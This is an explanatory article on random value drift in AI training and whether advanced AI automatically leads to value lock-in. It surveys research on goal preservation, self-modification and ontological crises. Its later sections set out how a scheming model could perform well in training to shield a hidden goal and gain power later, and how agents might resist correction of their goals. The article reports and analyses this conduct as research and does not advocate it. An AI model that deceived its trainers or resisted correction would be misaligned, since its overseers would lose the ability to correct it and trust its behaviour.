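# Random value drift in AI training and whether advanced AI leads automatically to lock-in

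## What implicit values, drift and lock-in mean

Value drift is a change in a system's values that neither its designers nor its earlier self intended. It matters in the study of artificial intelligence mostly because it bears on whether building an AI system as capable as a person would by itself fix the system's values, or anybody's, for good. Some people suspect it would, because software does not age and can be copied exactly. But today's AI systems get their values, insofar as they have any, from a learning process that nobody controls in detail, and a capable system will probably have to keep learning after that process ends. If learning can shift values, then a system's capability alone tells us little about whether its values will last.

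"Values" here means what a system in effect aims at or avoids, whether or not it feels anything. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses a similarly behavioural notion of a goal. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Such a system pursues a goal if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving it. It may still make mistakes, as long as they are accidents and not moves against the goal.

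### How a network comes to have values

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, determine which output follows from which input. Before training, the developer fills these in more or less at random, and the output is gibberish. Training then repeats a short cycle. The computer draws a small sample from the training data, runs the network on it and measures the error with a single number, the loss. It works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much. Then it moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is gradient descent, and one step of it looks like this:

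$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $L$ is the loss on the current sample, $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes (one per parameter), and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size.

A language model is first trained to predict text, which is the longest stage of training. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for finishing tasks. Anyone with access to the model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers train a value such as honesty only indirectly, by rewarding answers that look honest, and many small adjustments produce a network that mostly gives such answers. The network may aim at honesty or at seeming honest to whoever is checking, and the loss is the same in both cases as long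 as no check reveals the difference.

The values of such a system are implicit, meaning that its learned parameters carry them as a whole and no separate component specifies them. People therefore have to infer them from behaviour by putting the model in many situations, watching what it does and generalising. This inference depends on which situations are tested, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that testers cannot feasibly produce all of them, for instance those that unfold over long periods and would be too expensive to simulate. Researchers can also inspect every parameter, but it is hard to work out a system's aims from a billion numbers. In 2022 Finnveden and colleagues cited a team at OpenAI that had, with a lot of work, understood a small part of one network in great detail. They expected AI tools to make such work much cheaper eventually.

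An explicit goal, by contrast, sits in its own component, which the rest of the system consults. The standard example is a utility function, which scores every possible outcome so that the system can choose the action with the best expected score. A chess program has something like this on a small scale. It counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and its programmers can double the speed of its search or add new openings without changing those numbers. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be possible to build AGI with its goals cleanly separated in this way. They also note that the values of humans, the only available example of general intelligence, seem instead to be a mixture of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. Present-day neural networks seem closer to humans in this respect than to the chess program.

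Exact copying therefore does not settle whether a system's values will drift. Digital error correction, which stores and processes data with enough redundancy to repair chance damage, can keep a set of parameters intact for an extremely long time, but it does not prevent changes that come from processing data *correctly*. For example, a system might read a book and adjust its parameters in response, without any error occurring. If the same parameters hold its aims and its knowledge, the adjustment may change both. Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that this kind of drift would be exceptionally rare, though they say it is hard to be confident. They add that changes in what a system knows could also affect explicit goals, because most goals use concepts the system has learned. If its understanding of "democracy" shifts, it is unclear what happens to a goal of preserving democracy.

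### Random, directed and reflective change

Random drift in an AI system is a change in its values whose direction cannot be predicted from the training objective and differs between otherwise identical copies or runs. Similarly, identical twins might leave home with the same politics but vote for different parties ten years later because of the people each happened to share a flat with. An observer could not have predicted from their upbringing which way each twin would go.

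A toy case shows how training can leave room for such differences. Suppose a model has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, its output is their sum, and the right answer is always 1. The loss is then $(a+b-1)^2$. One run starts at $a = 0.9$, $b = -0.3$, and another at $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.5$. The slope is the same for both parameters, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts. The first run ends at $a = 1.1$, $b = -0.1$, and the second at $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.7$. Both end with zero loss, and loss is the only measure that training uses. Raising $a$ while lowering $b$ by the same amount is a flat direction, a way of changing the parameters that leaves average training error unchanged. A two-parameter model does not value anything, but if something relevant to values varied along a flat direction in a large network, the training error would give no reason to correct it.

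Directed change is change that training, data or competition pushes the same way each time. If a shop pays its staff by commission, many of them will come to care more about closing the sale than about whether the customer needs the product. The owner may not have wanted or foreseen this, but it would happen again with new staff. So a change can be unintended without being random. Comparing many copies of a system can expose random drift, because the copies change in different ways. It is much less effective at exposing common-cause drift, which changes many copies in the same way because they share data, design or experience.

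Reflective change comes from new facts or arguments, and the system that changes endorses it. For example, someone reads about how factory farms keep pigs, gives up pork, and believes they were right to change.

Finnveden and colleagues list several causes of change in human values: starvation and other biological conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Their explanation is that humans evolved to pursue heuristic goals that used to go along with reproductive success, rather than to pursue reproductive success intentionally. Which heuristics worked best depended on a person's hunger, age and company. A developer with a good understanding of how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove such triggers. And if an AI explicitly optimised for something extremely close to what its training rewards, it is much less clear why training would ever favour a change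 of goal. This is a fair reason not to assume that AI values would change as human values do, though it depends on strong assumptions about what developers will understand.

Reflective change is harder to tell apart from drift than the pork example suggests. An AI that applies an old goal to a changed world has to learn a lot first, and its verdicts will shift as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues say that whether a shift is drift depends on the goal, but they offer some grounds for suspicion. A shift is suspect if the original values were so clear that any sensible listener would see that it contradicts them. It is also suspect if a less-informed version of the system, given a faithful summary of what the newer version wants, would be confident that the newer version had broken a rule the less-informed version never wanted broken. A third ground is that the newer version's judgment depends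 on the order in which it met the arguments, which by its own standards shouldn't matter. Random drift would tend to show up in this last way, as disagreement between copies that had read the same things in a different order.

### Where the change can happen

Every training step changes the model's parameters. The random starting parameters and the order of the training samples usually differ between runs, so two runs of the same recipe may produce different models. An untrained network has no real aims, so early in training there is little that could drift. By the later stages of post-training the model may have aims, and further steps can shift them.

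Values can also change when a developer replaces one model with the next. The successor often starts from fresh parameters, so it inherits nothing directly from the old network. What the two models share then depends on what the developer passes along, such as written guidelines, data on people's preferences, or text that the older model produced. Finnveden and colleagues mention that because values transfer imperfectly between human generations, some people might prefer to hand control to an AGI that mostly shared their values and would never need to hand over again. A company that releases a new model every few months reintroduces these hand-overs.

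After release, most current models keep their parameters fixed during use, but their behaviour can still vary with a long conversation or with notes saved from earlier sessions. A system that also updates its parameters from experience can change more. Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI working in the world must change somewhat, because it needs to learn detailed facts and adapt its rules of thumb to local conditions.

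Evidence about one of these settings transfers poorly to the others. If two training runs produce different results, it does not follow that a released model's values will change after release. Freezing a released model's parameters also does not guarantee what goals its successor will have.

### Lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event after which an important feature of the long-run future, which could previously have turned out in many ways, is far less uncertain. Values are locked in when the range of possible values has narrowed and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values outside that range. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. They also count lock-ins that end sooner, if they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is.

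Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* uses "lock-in" to mean that key things about a society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), describes value lock-in as the moment when the values that control actions stop changing, and goes on to dispute MacAskill's use of the idea. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord writes of key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires deciding who is able to make a change, which is awkward when the actors are machines built to dislike certain changes. They concede that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess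 from a thoughtful society that has reflected long enough to be unlikely to change its mind.

Whether drift rules out lock-in depends on how lock-in is defined. If lock-in means that values stop changing, any continuing drift rules it out. If it means that the range of values has narrowed, an AI's values could drift forever within a small range and the world would still be locked in. Constant values aren't enough for lock-in either, since a single AI whose values never change locks in nothing if it has no power. Drift today also doesn't rule out lock-in later, because a world could change for centuries and then reach an absorbing state, which a changing process can enter but not leave.

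Three claims of very different strength are also easy to confuse. Lock-in is feasible if determined people with the right technology could bring it about. It is likely if they probably will. It is automatic if building AGI would cause it without anyone trying. *AGI and Lock-in* is almost entirely about feasibility. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values without loss and, with sufficient investment, to build institutions out of AGI systems that pursue those values faithfully. Such an institution could last for at least millions of years if it had the backing of most of the world's economic and military power and could defend itself. Somebody would have to decide to take these steps and pay for them. They might not be possible as soon as AGI arrives, because AI with the right stabilising features could take longer to develop.

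The arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption seem solid to them. They are less certain that AI systems can be made to hold the intended aims and keep holding them, and they admit to having no arguments that "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". Overall, they still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate, for practical purposes, any unwanted internal drift.

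They come closest to claiming that advanced AI leads automatically to lock-in when they speculate that the world's values might stabilise by default if four conditions held together, a combination they call "not very unlikely". No major technology would remain to be invented, and humans would no longer die of old age. People could cheaply and stably align AGI with any goal, meaning that they could make it aim at what they intended. AI systems would also be equally good at gathering resources and influence whatever their final goals, so no set of values could outcompete the rest. Because the speculation assumes that AI goals stay stable, it isn't evidence that they do.

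Karnofsky is similarly careful and notes that a government that could achieve lock-in might not choose to. He treats the idea as one of the weaker points in his series of essays, which argues that this century may be the most important in history. For support he links to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who, he says, argues that digital error correction could bring quite extreme levels of stability. The published abstract of those notes, Riedel (2021), *Value lock-in notes*, is labelled on its page as AI-generated, so its wording is not Riedel's. According to the abstract, if there is a stable, goal-oriented AGI, it will be technologically feasible for that agent to fix its goals permanently. This argument assumes stability, so someone who doubts that a trained network would have stable goals can accept the conditional and still deny that it applies.

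*AGI and Lock-in*, parts of which began as an unfinished report by Riedel, discusses the premise, and whether it holds appears to depend on how the AI is built. A system with an explicit goal may have its own reason to protect that goal, since a changed successor would pursue something else, but a system with implicit values may not be able to tell exactly what to protect. So we need to ask separately, for each kind of system, whether its values drift at random and what would keep them stable.

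## An agent whose goal is stored separately

Suppose a developer builds an AI agent with an explicit goal, stored as a utility function in a separate file. The agent learns new facts, moves to faster hardware and rewrites its own planning software, but none of this changes the file. Lock-in comes closest to being automatic in this kind of AI, because the agent has a reason to keep the file as it is and ordinary computer engineering can stop the file from decaying.

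### Why the agent would refuse a new goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something counteracted them. One is a tendency to protect the utility function. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent chooses between actions by predicting what each would lead to and scoring the result with its utility function.
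2. Replacing the utility function is one more possible action, so the agent scores it the same way, with the function it has *now*.
3. After the replacement, the agent's future self would work towards the new goal. It would do less for the old goal and might even work against it.
4. By the present function, that future scores worse, so the agent turns the replacement down.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend its future destroying what it now wants to protect. The agent has reason to resist this change as long as it cares about books and can foresee what the change would do to them, even if it isn't attached to its identity.

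The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency goal-content integrity. He restricts it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will drop a subgoal whenever it finds a better route, as a chess player drops an opening that keeps losing. Bostrom also thinks that for software, keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can make exact duplicates of itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as another copy has the same final goals. He returned to the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the book's general rule is that all agents are likely to adopt as a subgoal anything that is likely to help with almost any final goal in a wide range of environments.

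Both men list exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will almost never matter. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also change its goal to influence how others respond to it. For example, an agent that visibly values revenge, even when taking revenge harms it, can deter attackers, and one that visibly values keeping its promises can make deals that others would miss out on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds cases where the system is in a weak position. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer a partly altered goal to destruction.

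In each of these cases, the agent still decides based on its present goal. The resulting change isn't random drift, because someone who knew the agent's goal and circumstances could predict it. The exceptions based on threats and bargains also seem to matter less as an agent gets more powerful, since an agent with no serious rivals has little need to impress or appease anybody. Such an agent's values would matter most for lock-in.

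### The agents for which the argument fails

Step two depends on how the designer built the agent, because an agent doesn't have to score the future with its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically how different designs behave. In one version of its model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and its next utility function at every step, so it can change its goal at any time.

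Their running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. The interface has a bug. If the agent types a certain command instead of a move, its utility function becomes "1, whatever happens", which is the highest score possible. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. An agent of the type that Everitt and colleagues call realistic uses, in slightly simplified notation,

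$$Q_t(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

The value $Q_t(a)$ of an action $a$ is the expected score at this step plus the value of everything afterwards. The agent's current utility function is $u_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The policy $\pi_{t+1}$ is the rule for choosing actions that the agent will actually follow from the next step on, including the effects of any change it makes to itself. The subscript on $V_t$ means that the current utility function also scores that later behaviour.

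A hedonistic agent uses the next utility function, $u_{t+1}$, instead of the current one, $u_t$. An ignorant agent uses the current function but predicts its future behaviour as if its policy could never change.

To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose each step is one game. The agent wins 60% of games while it tries to win and 10% once it no longer cares, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Winning every game would then be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The table gives the value of all games from the next one on.

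| Design | Value of keeping the goal | Value of typing the command | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | types it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | is indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | refuses |

After typing the command, the hedonistic agent has no reason to play chess well. Everitt and colleagues think that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent fails by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits without seeing why that matters. Its calculations favor neither keeping nor changing its goal, so its position resembles a flat direction in training. Two copies that broke this tie differently could end up with different goals, so random drift is possible even when the goal is stored separately.

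Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the formula above, every policy it later gives itself will choose actions that the *original* utility function rates as highly as the original policy's. The proof goes one step at a time. If the agent switched to a policy that would act worse after some observation, its expected total utility would fall, because every observation in the model has some chance of occurring. An optimal agent would therefore have kept its old policy. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

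The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do. This seems to be the biggest gap between the agent in the theorem and any real one, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing the assumption an important next step. A system with imperfect foresight could install a supposedly faster planner that misreads the utility function in rare situations. The theorem also covers only changes the agent makes to itself, not changes a developer or a thief might make to the file. And it doesn't rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened. In that case the goal has not drifted, because the agent is still pursuing a badly written goal as written.

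### Protecting the file from damage

An agent that would never choose to change its goal could still lose it to a faulty memory chip. Omohundro expects such an agent to store its data redundantly and check it for errors, which calculations show would be very effective.

Take a single bit, a 0 or a 1, and keep three copies. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the computer goes with the majority. The vote fails only if at least two copies are wrong:

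$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

That is about 3 in a trillion, so tripling the storage makes errors more than 300,000 times rarer. With five copies, three have to fail together, and the chance of an error drops to about $10^{-17}$.

If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being damaged each year, and the computer compares the copies every year and corrects any that disagree with the majority, a file of a billion bits stored in three copies would pick up one wrong bit about every 330 years. With five copies, this would take about 100 million years, and with seven, nearly 30 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues note that more efficient codes need much less extra storage than plain copying. A system can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each part on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. The extra computing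 this takes stays manageable even for enormous calculations.

All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a meteor that hits a computer and damages every bit at once. They propose keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. The scheme would still fail if an attacker could reach all the places, or if the program that compares the copies had a fault.

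Error correction works by looking for disagreement, which is why it protects storage but not the results of correct processing. Three computers that run the same learning program on the same book will all calculate the same new parameters, so the vote is unanimous. If the goal has its own file, though, learning never writes to that file. Any difference between the file and its copies is then an error by definition, and the computer can undo it. (Voting among whole AI systems, which might catch some changes that come from learning, is a different safeguard.)

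### Is lock-in then the default?

Finnveden and colleagues posted a summary of *AGI and Lock-in* on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022. They kept mentioning a stable institution, but one reader suggested that lock-in would be the default without one if designers could cleanly separate an AGI's goals from the rest of its cognition. The reader's exceptions were an AGI that somehow valued being corrected and one that was uncertain about its goal.

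The author who replied accepted much of this. He wrote that if a system's goals were cleanly separated from the rest of it, there was a straightforward argument that storing the "values-file" with enough redundancy and error correction could preserve them. He said this would make the section on the stability of goals mostly irrelevant, and that he had mostly imagined an AGI with implicit values while writing. He thought most of the other sections would still matter to anyone not yet convinced that stable AGI systems would make worldwide lock-in possible.

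His answer is about what someone *could* do with the file, whereas the reader had asked what would happen by default. The goal-preservation argument gives some reason to expect redundant storage by default, because a realistic agent would arrange it itself. So the reader seems roughly right about the values of such an agent. But even if such agents were powerful, a thousand of them, each with a different permanent goal, would leave the world's values undecided, at least until some of them won or they reached a settlement. The developer of a single agent might also switch it off before it could prevent this, and build another with a different file.

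### How the goal can shift while the file stays the same

As with the goal of preserving democracy, a stored goal relies on concepts that learning can change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) calls the result an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as basic objects. The stored utility function is unchanged, but the agent can't apply it until it translates it into the terms of the new model.

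De Blanc tested a translation method on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The method looks for mappings in both directions between the old and new models of the corridor, so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as well as possible. In the best solution, the new right end corresponded to the old one, so the agent would go where most people would expect. The new middle place corresponded about half to each of the two old middle places.

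De Blanc's program started its search from random numbers and found several different solutions over ten runs, of which he reports the best. He does not say whether any of the others would have sent the agent somewhere else. But if an agent used a search like this for a much harder translation, two identical copies might settle on different readings of the same goal, which would be random drift even though the goal file was perfectly preserved. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally practical for large models. Defining the goal purely in terms of sensor readings would avoid the problem, since the set of possible readings doesn't change. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and a sensor reading is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

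Bad reasoning can have a similar effect without any new ontology. In another comment under the forum post, Wei Dai imagines a civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds a convincing argument for a device that is supposed to produce pleasure twice as efficiently, but the argument exploits a flaw in the AI's reasoning and the device produces something else. Other systems share the flaw and accept the argument too, so comparing them doesn't expose the error. This would look like common-cause drift, although nobody's utility function has changed. Finnveden broadly agreed, and suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AI systems review it. That should help with mistakes that depend on circumstances, but it is less clear whether it would help with a flaw that every reviewer shares.

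An agent may also value being corrected, which was the exception the reader on the forum allowed for. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does not, and they treat this as a drawback because the agent will resist if its designers try to fix a mistake in its utility function. They also mention designs in which the utility function changes as the agent learns what people want. A realistic agent of this kind would want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning, because the later functions are worse by the standard of its present one.

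The designers could instead write the openness into the goal. For example, an agent's goal could be to carry out whatever the trustees of a certain charity decide. The agent would protect that goal from tampering and obey the trustees permanently, but its actions would change with every new board, so its effect on the world's values would depend on the trustees.

### Whether AI systems will have such a file

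Omohundro expected AI systems to develop explicit goals even if their builders didn't provide them. In his 2008 talk he said that the first systems might have goals buried implicitly in a complicated algorithm. Such a system would realise that its future versions would also modify themselves, and would serve its present goals only if it made those goals very clear. It would also want to remove inconsistencies. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so could drive in circles forever, using up fuel and gaining nothing. A system that removed all such loops would act as if it were maximising a single utility function. If he is right, having an explicit goal is close to an absorbing state, since systems with implicit values would tend to move into it and then resist leaving.

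Bostrom gives a reason to doubt the pressure towards consistency. An agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping some of them, and it saves the effort of resolving them. Writing down implicit values also seems to risk random drift, because the system first has to work out what those values are. If it gets this slightly wrong, it will then carefully preserve the error, and two copies might make different errors.

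*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that values cannot be formalised as a utility function. Living things tell good from bad through many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, and on this view no single function could combine them. This is a theoretical argument about the values of organisms, and it doesn't prevent a developer from storing a simple goal such as winning at chess. But if it is correct, the most reliable route to lock-in would mainly work for goals that leave out most of what people care about. Finnveden and colleagues suggest getting around this by preserving an entire mind and asking it about each new choice. The stored mind would then have implicit values of its own, and it would need to learn about a new situation before it could judge it.

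Today's leading AI systems do not store their goals in a separate component. The nearest thing is probably a written instruction that a language model reads at the start of a task. A computer can store the text perfectly, but what the model does with it depends on parameters set by training. However, an AI system may have a motive to preserve its goals even if they are not stored separately. In late 2024 researchers reported that a language model had given preserving its values as a reason for its behaviour in training, and some people suspect that goals could stop changing under training for a related reason.

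## A goal whose content training never tests

An AI system that wanted to keep its values through training could try to perform well so that training would change it little. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether advanced systems would do this. He calls a model a schemer if it understands its own training and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He considered a goal-directed model, trained with standard methods, that understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than a human. He put the chance that scheming would explain a substantial part of its good performance at roughly 25%.

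A model might ultimately want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, a stock example of an unintended goal. Training rewards it for writing code, which it doesn't care about, but it has worked out that gradient descent will alter it if its code is bad, and that the altered model may not want paperclips. So it writes the best code it can and waits until it is powerful and no longer being trained. An agent with a separate goal file has the same motive to preserve its goal, but this model's goal is stored in parameters that training can change, so its plan works only if performing well protects the goal.

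### Would the goal stop changing?

According to what Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, the goals of such a model would basically stop changing once it started to play along with training. The argument divides the model into an engine for achieving goals and a slot that holds the current goal. Once that goal leads the model to seek as much reward as it can, the engine is already aimed in the best direction, and changing the goal could only make its aim worse. Gradient descent would therefore keep improving the engine, for example by making the model a better programmer, and leave the goal unchanged.

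This works best if slot and engine are separate. In a messier system, the habits and patterns of attention that make the model good at its work would also be part of what it cares about. Carlsmith illustrates this with an altruist who has no interest in bricks. A trillionaire offers him billions of dollars, to spend on whatever he likes, if he first stacks bricks in the desert for a million years. Throughout, a machine connected to his brain will adjust his neurons to make whatever he did when he stacked well more likely and whatever he did when he stacked badly less likely.

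The crystallization hypothesis implies that he should take the deal, because if he always stacks as well as he can, the machine will only improve his stacking and leave his altruism unchanged. Carlsmith doubts this. He finds it plausible that the man would come to love the details of good stacking and feel disgust at a badly laid brick. In another example, an animal rights activist works at a factory farm for decades, with the same machine attached, to earn money for animal charities. She might become hardened to the animals around her and still donate the money at the end.

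These thought experiments are about human brains, so they don't establish that an AI system would be messy in the same way. But they do show how much the hypothesis depends on the separate slot, which today's networks don't appear to have. The change they describe is also directed rather than random, because a thousand altruists, each in a different desert, would all become fonder of bricks.

It is unclear how far the drift would go. Carlsmith's intuition is that if training pushes hard for maximum reward, the goals will probably keep changing until they reach a form that earns it, such as an obsession with bricks. With less pressure, the changes might stay small. He also points out that a schemer puts effort into thinking about its training and checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. A model that simply liked the task would not need this effort, so training might gradually turn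 the schemer into such a model.

### Paperclips or staples

A different objection, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, applies even if the slot is perfectly separate. Suppose gradient descent changed the model's goal from paperclips to staples. The model would still seek to survive training and gain power, so it would write equally good code. It would get the same reward, so training would not push the goal back toward paperclips.

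Bank managers who promote the hardest-working trainees are in a similar position. One trainee wants the money for a yacht and another wants it for a hospital, but both stay late and both get promoted. The managers' choices favour people with a strong reason to want money, whatever that reason is.

The crystallization argument shows at most that training would keep the goal within the set of goals that make the model play along with training. Carlsmith says that within this set the goal seems free to "float around". He adds that it could also shift because of regularization, meaning any training pressure other than the pressure to reduce error. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that noise or regularization could nudge the goal towards something simpler, which would free some of the network's capacity for other skills.

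Such changes would be hard to spot from outside. Anyone who tested the model's code before and after the switch from paperclips to staples would get the same results. Testing the goal itself would require a situation in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, but a schemer tries to behave well in any situation that might be a test.

### Why expecting drift removes the motive

If the paperclip model knew that training would turn it into a staple model anyway, it would have much less reason to play along. Suppose it could make 2 tonnes of paperclips by acting on its goal now, while playing along would give it a 10% chance of making 100 tonnes later if its goal survives. If the goal survives with probability $p$, playing along yields $10p$ tonnes on average, which is more than 2 tonnes only if $p$ is above 20%. A model that expected its goal to drift among hundreds of equally suitable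 ones would put $p$ far below that.

Training would produce the staple model only if it also performed well. But the staple model would face the same threat, so it might also refuse to perform well. Then it would earn less reward, training wouldn't move the paperclip model towards it, and the paperclip model could safely perform well after all. But the same argument applies to the staple model, so it could safely perform well too, which brings back the threat and starts the reasoning over.

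Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve this in detail, but he notes that all these models are in similar positions, so the strategy probably works for all of them or for none. He guesses that a paperclip model wouldn't play along with training if it knew that training would turn it into a staple model, unless models with different goals had some elaborate way of cooperating.

A model might also tolerate some change. If training made it want only blue paperclips, the paint would use up some resources, but most of the value by its original goal would remain. It could also care about something that survives a change of goal, such as its own continued existence or AIs in general having power. Or the alternative to playing along could be worse. A man already trapped in the desert might stack bricks as well as he can because a failed escape would make the machine change him more. In the example above,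 if developers would catch and retrain any model that made paperclips early, acting now would be worth close to nothing, and even a small $p$ might be enough to make playing along worthwhile.

Some people imagine a more active defence, in which the model arranges its own thinking so that any change to its goal would wreck its performance. For instance, it could check whether it still wants paperclips and fail at the task if it doesn't. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any model that isn't wildly superhuman. Gradient descent responds to the effects of tiny changes, so the check would have to detect tiny changes in the goal, and gradient descent might also remove the check.

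So floating seems most likely in models that don't foresee it or don't mind it. Floating also wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in. If a schemer gained power and escaped further training, it would have the usual reason to protect whatever goal it held at that moment. If the goal had floated until then, its content would be a matter of chance, and the model might preserve it for a very long time.

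### How far noise can carry a parameter

Grace's objection shows that nothing holds the content of the goal in place. Whether anything would *move* it is a separate question, and simple mathematics helps here. Take a parameter $\theta$ that makes no difference to the average training error. Its average gradient is zero, but each step uses only a small sample of data, and one sample may push the parameter up slightly while the next pushes it down. If the push at step $t$ is $\varepsilon_t$, and the pushes are independent with an average of zero and a typical size of $\sigma$, then after $T$ steps

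$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

The standard deviation is the typical distance from the starting point. It grows because the pushes mostly cancel, but not completely. This is a random walk. With pushes of 0.001, the typical distance is 0.01 after a hundred steps, 0.1 after ten thousand and 1.0 after a million. Two copies that started out identical but met the training samples in different orders would typically end up about 1.4 apart. (The numbers are only illustrative. Pushes shrink along with the step size $\eta$, which developers usually lower towards the end of training.)

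Developers often add weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks every parameter by a small fraction $\lambda$ at each step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The further the parameter gets from zero, the more strongly weight decay pulls it back. Eventually the pull balances the noise, and the variance $V$ (the square of the standard deviation) stays the same from one step to the next:

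$$V = (1-\lambda)^2 V + \sigma^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.00001$, the variance levels off at 0.05, which is a standard deviation of about 0.22. Weight decay therefore keeps the parameter within a range, but it doesn't preserve the starting value. What remains of that value halves about every 69,000 steps, and less than a twenty-thousandth of it is left after a million steps. If the parameter carried part of a goal, that part would lose almost all of its original content even though the parameter stayed within its range.

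This assumes that individual samples push the parameter, which isn't true of every flat direction. In the earlier toy model whose output is $a + b$, every sample changes both parameters equally, even if its answer is a little too high or too low. No sample pushes the model along its flat direction, so the difference between $a$ and $b$ never changes.

The same could be true of paperclips and staples. If swapping one for the other makes no difference to the model's output on *any* training example, every gradient in that direction is zero and noise can't move the goal. Weight decay would still shrink the parameters that carry it, but identically in every copy, so the goal would fade predictably rather than drift at random. The goal can drift at random only if its content slightly affects the output on individual examples, in ways that cancel on average. A paperclip goal might make the model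 very slightly more likely to write about wire, which would help on some examples and hurt on others.

This kind of side effect is more likely in a tangled network than in one with a clean slot. In experiments, training language models on narrow data has changed their behaviour in many other areas, which suggests that those models are fairly tangled. Tangling also exposes the goal to the pressure in the brick example, where the work itself changes what the worker cares about. A clean slot would reduce both problems, although its content could still shift whenever the model consulted it while reasoning and doing so affected the output.

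Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found a precise version of this need for entanglement in a network that learns to represent the directions in which its input varies most and to ignore the rest. After it has learned this, the size of each update depends on the relevant part of the input multiplied by the irrelevant part, so an input with only one of the two causes no change. When both occur together, the network changes slightly, and over time its representation of the relevant inputs rotates, though it still does the task equally well. The drift was faster when the irrelevant part varied more or had more dimensions. Pashakhanloo also found that drift depended on irrelevant inputs in three other kinds of network, two of which learn by gradient descent.

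A representation here is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside the network. It can change without affecting behaviour, as long as the later parts of the network that read the pattern adjust. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports a simulation in which errors on new examples stayed low while the whole network kept learning. Performance became much worse when the researchers froze the layer that reads the pattern and let the rest drift without a learning signal.

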